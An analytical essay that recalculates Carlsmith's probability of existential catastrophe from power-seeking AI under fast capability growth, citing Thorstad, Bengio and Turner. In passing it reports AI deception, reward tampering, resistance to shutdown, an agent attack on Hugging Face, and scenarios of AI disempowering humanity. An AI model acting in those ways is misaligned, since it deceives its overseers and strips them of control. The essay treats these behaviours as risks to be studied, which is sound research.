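| Alignment difficulty: agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed agents seek power in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
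| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1%. He uses "powerful AI agents" to mean systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

Growth evidence bears most directly on feasibility. Given the progress from 2019 to 2025 and the more than forty years left until 2070, someone could reasonably raise the 65% feasibility estimate almost to certainty. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He likewise uses the speed of recent advances to support his premise that people could build such systems. He treats the incentive to build them and the difficulty of aligning them as separate premises.

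Making feasibility certain multiplies Carlsmith's total by 1/0.65, a rise of 54%, and brings it to 7.9%. No evidence about feasibility, however good, can raise it further. Other changes have larger effects:

| Change to the 2021 figures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility certain | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and incentives certain | 9.9% |
| Feasibility certain, alignment difficulty 60% | 11.9% |
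| Feasibility certain, alignment difficulty and disempowerment both 60% | 17.8% |
| Feasibility certain, disempowerment 20% | 4.0% |

The estimate stays just under 10%, even though growth arguably also settles the question of incentives, given how much companies now spend.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new breakdown there, but the table shows that if he kept the same six premises, greater confidence that powerful AI would arrive and that people would want to build it could not alone have raised his estimate that far. He must have raised at least one of the other four numbers. He wrote the note six months before ChatGPT came out, when more than half of the period covered by the growth premise still lay ahead, so scaling advocates can't cite his higher figure as a response to most of the growth they describe.

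Carlsmith's estimate also isn't the probability that the scaling reply needs. He neither assumes nor rules out an intelligence explosion, so his 5.1% is the total probability of catastrophe, $P(C)$. The scaling reply needs $P(C \mid \neg S)$, the probability of catastrophe if the singularity hypothesis is false. As an invented example, suppose he gave the hypothesis a 10% chance and put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it were true. That would account for two of his 5.1 percentage points, and the probability without an explosion would be about 3.4%. The real adjustment could be smaller, but it would still lower the estimate as long as an explosion would make catastrophe more likely.

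### Does growth make AI harder to align?

To get well above 8%, the advocate has to argue that fast growth also raises the later factors. The simplest argument is that AI that arrives earlier has more time to go wrong. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes before 2070, so powerful AI that arrives in 2030 has forty years to cause one, while AI that arrives in 2050 has twenty. If his 7.9% assumed a twenty-year window and a constant yearly risk, the same yearly risk over forty years would add up to about 15%. But the risk probably wouldn't be constant. If people either solve the alignment problem or lose control in the first decade, the remaining three decades add little risk. The 15% is therefore closer to an upper limit on this effect than to a best guess.

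Faster growth also leaves less time to fix each failure before the next generation of systems arrives. Carlsmith adds that safety measures may cost money or reduce performance, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage in a race. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will design vaccines and win elections in return for food. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, the benefits would tempt somebody into using them.

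Since late 2024, much of the growth has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores well, even if it isn't what developers want. Bengio and colleagues think more compute makes this problem worse, because a stronger system is better at finding the gap between the two. They cite experiments in which models became more susceptible to misalignment and deceptive behaviour as training compute increased. They also worry about reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that scores it. One developer has seen a model try this and fail. If tampering were possible, a system could best maximise its reward by seizing the mechanism and stopping anyone from taking it back, so it would have a reason to resist people whatever its original task.

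Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that AI systems would therefore seek it, and that they would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third leads to catastrophe. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Advocates of the instrumental convergence argument have to show that developers will deploy systems so indifferent to people that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

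Thorstad expects AI systems to learn the wrong goal less often as they grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations in training. The well-known cases mostly involve very simple programs. One learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gave everyone tumours in order to run more trials. As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with that aim. It rejected Russell's plan on moral grounds.

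GPT-4o's right answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith would also predict it, because he expects a capable system to understand what people want whether or not it shares their goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. But Thorstad is right that no known example comes close to the indifference that a catastrophe would require, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't change that.

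Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that agents normally seek power. In the best-known result, Alexander Turner and co-authors count the possible ways of assigning value to outcomes. Suppose that shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on lets an agent choose among three. If the values of the four states are shuffled at random, the agent must stay on to reach the best one three times out of four. So most possible sets of values favour avoiding shutdown, and the majority grows with the number of options the agent keeps by staying on.

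Thorstad has two good replies. First, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. The same method of counting states implies that most agents would enter the network and count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see that the harmless states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do. Second, he argues that the number of possible values shows little about which ones training will produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but it isn't luck that most people wouldn't rob her.

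The theorems don't depend on how fast capabilities grow, so they support a scaling advocate's risk estimate no more than a slower forecaster's. Fast growth does add two reasons to raise the figure for alignment difficulty somewhat: the shortage of time and developers' current heavy reliance on rewards. How much to raise it depends on whether AI systems behave better as they understand more, which nobody has measured at the level of ability in question.

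### Does it make disempowerment more likely?

The number Thorstad has criticised most directly is Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, which he says Carlsmith doesn't argue for at length. The criticism seems fair, since Carlsmith introduces his list of mechanisms as speculative and incomplete, and says it is far from certain that power-seeking systems would succeed. The 40% is a judgment about a situation nobody has seen, in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage and people are trying to stop them.

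A scaling advocate can argue that rapid growth raises the risk estimate, because AI systems would be more capable when problems begin, and so more likely to defeat their opponents, and people would have had fewer small failures to learn from. Carlsmith lists fast escalation among the main ways correction could fail, because it causes general upheaval and turns a short lead in time into a large advantage in capability.

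The same growth, if it stays exponential, would also help a rogue system's opponents. Rivals would remain within a fixed ratio of the leader, so the rogue system would face others nearly as capable, some of them working for its opponents. The skills that have grown fastest are in software, where defenders can use them too, while the abilities an AI would need to hold power in the physical world have no comparable record of growth. Carlsmith's estimate covers the whole contest between AI and people, and a chart of AI progress alone can't determine the outcome.

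The estimate is sensitive to this judgment. Someone might conclude from growth that feasibility is certain, but also that gradual progress gives defenders time to learn. If they then cut the disempowerment figure from 40% to 26%, the total would fall back to 5.1%.
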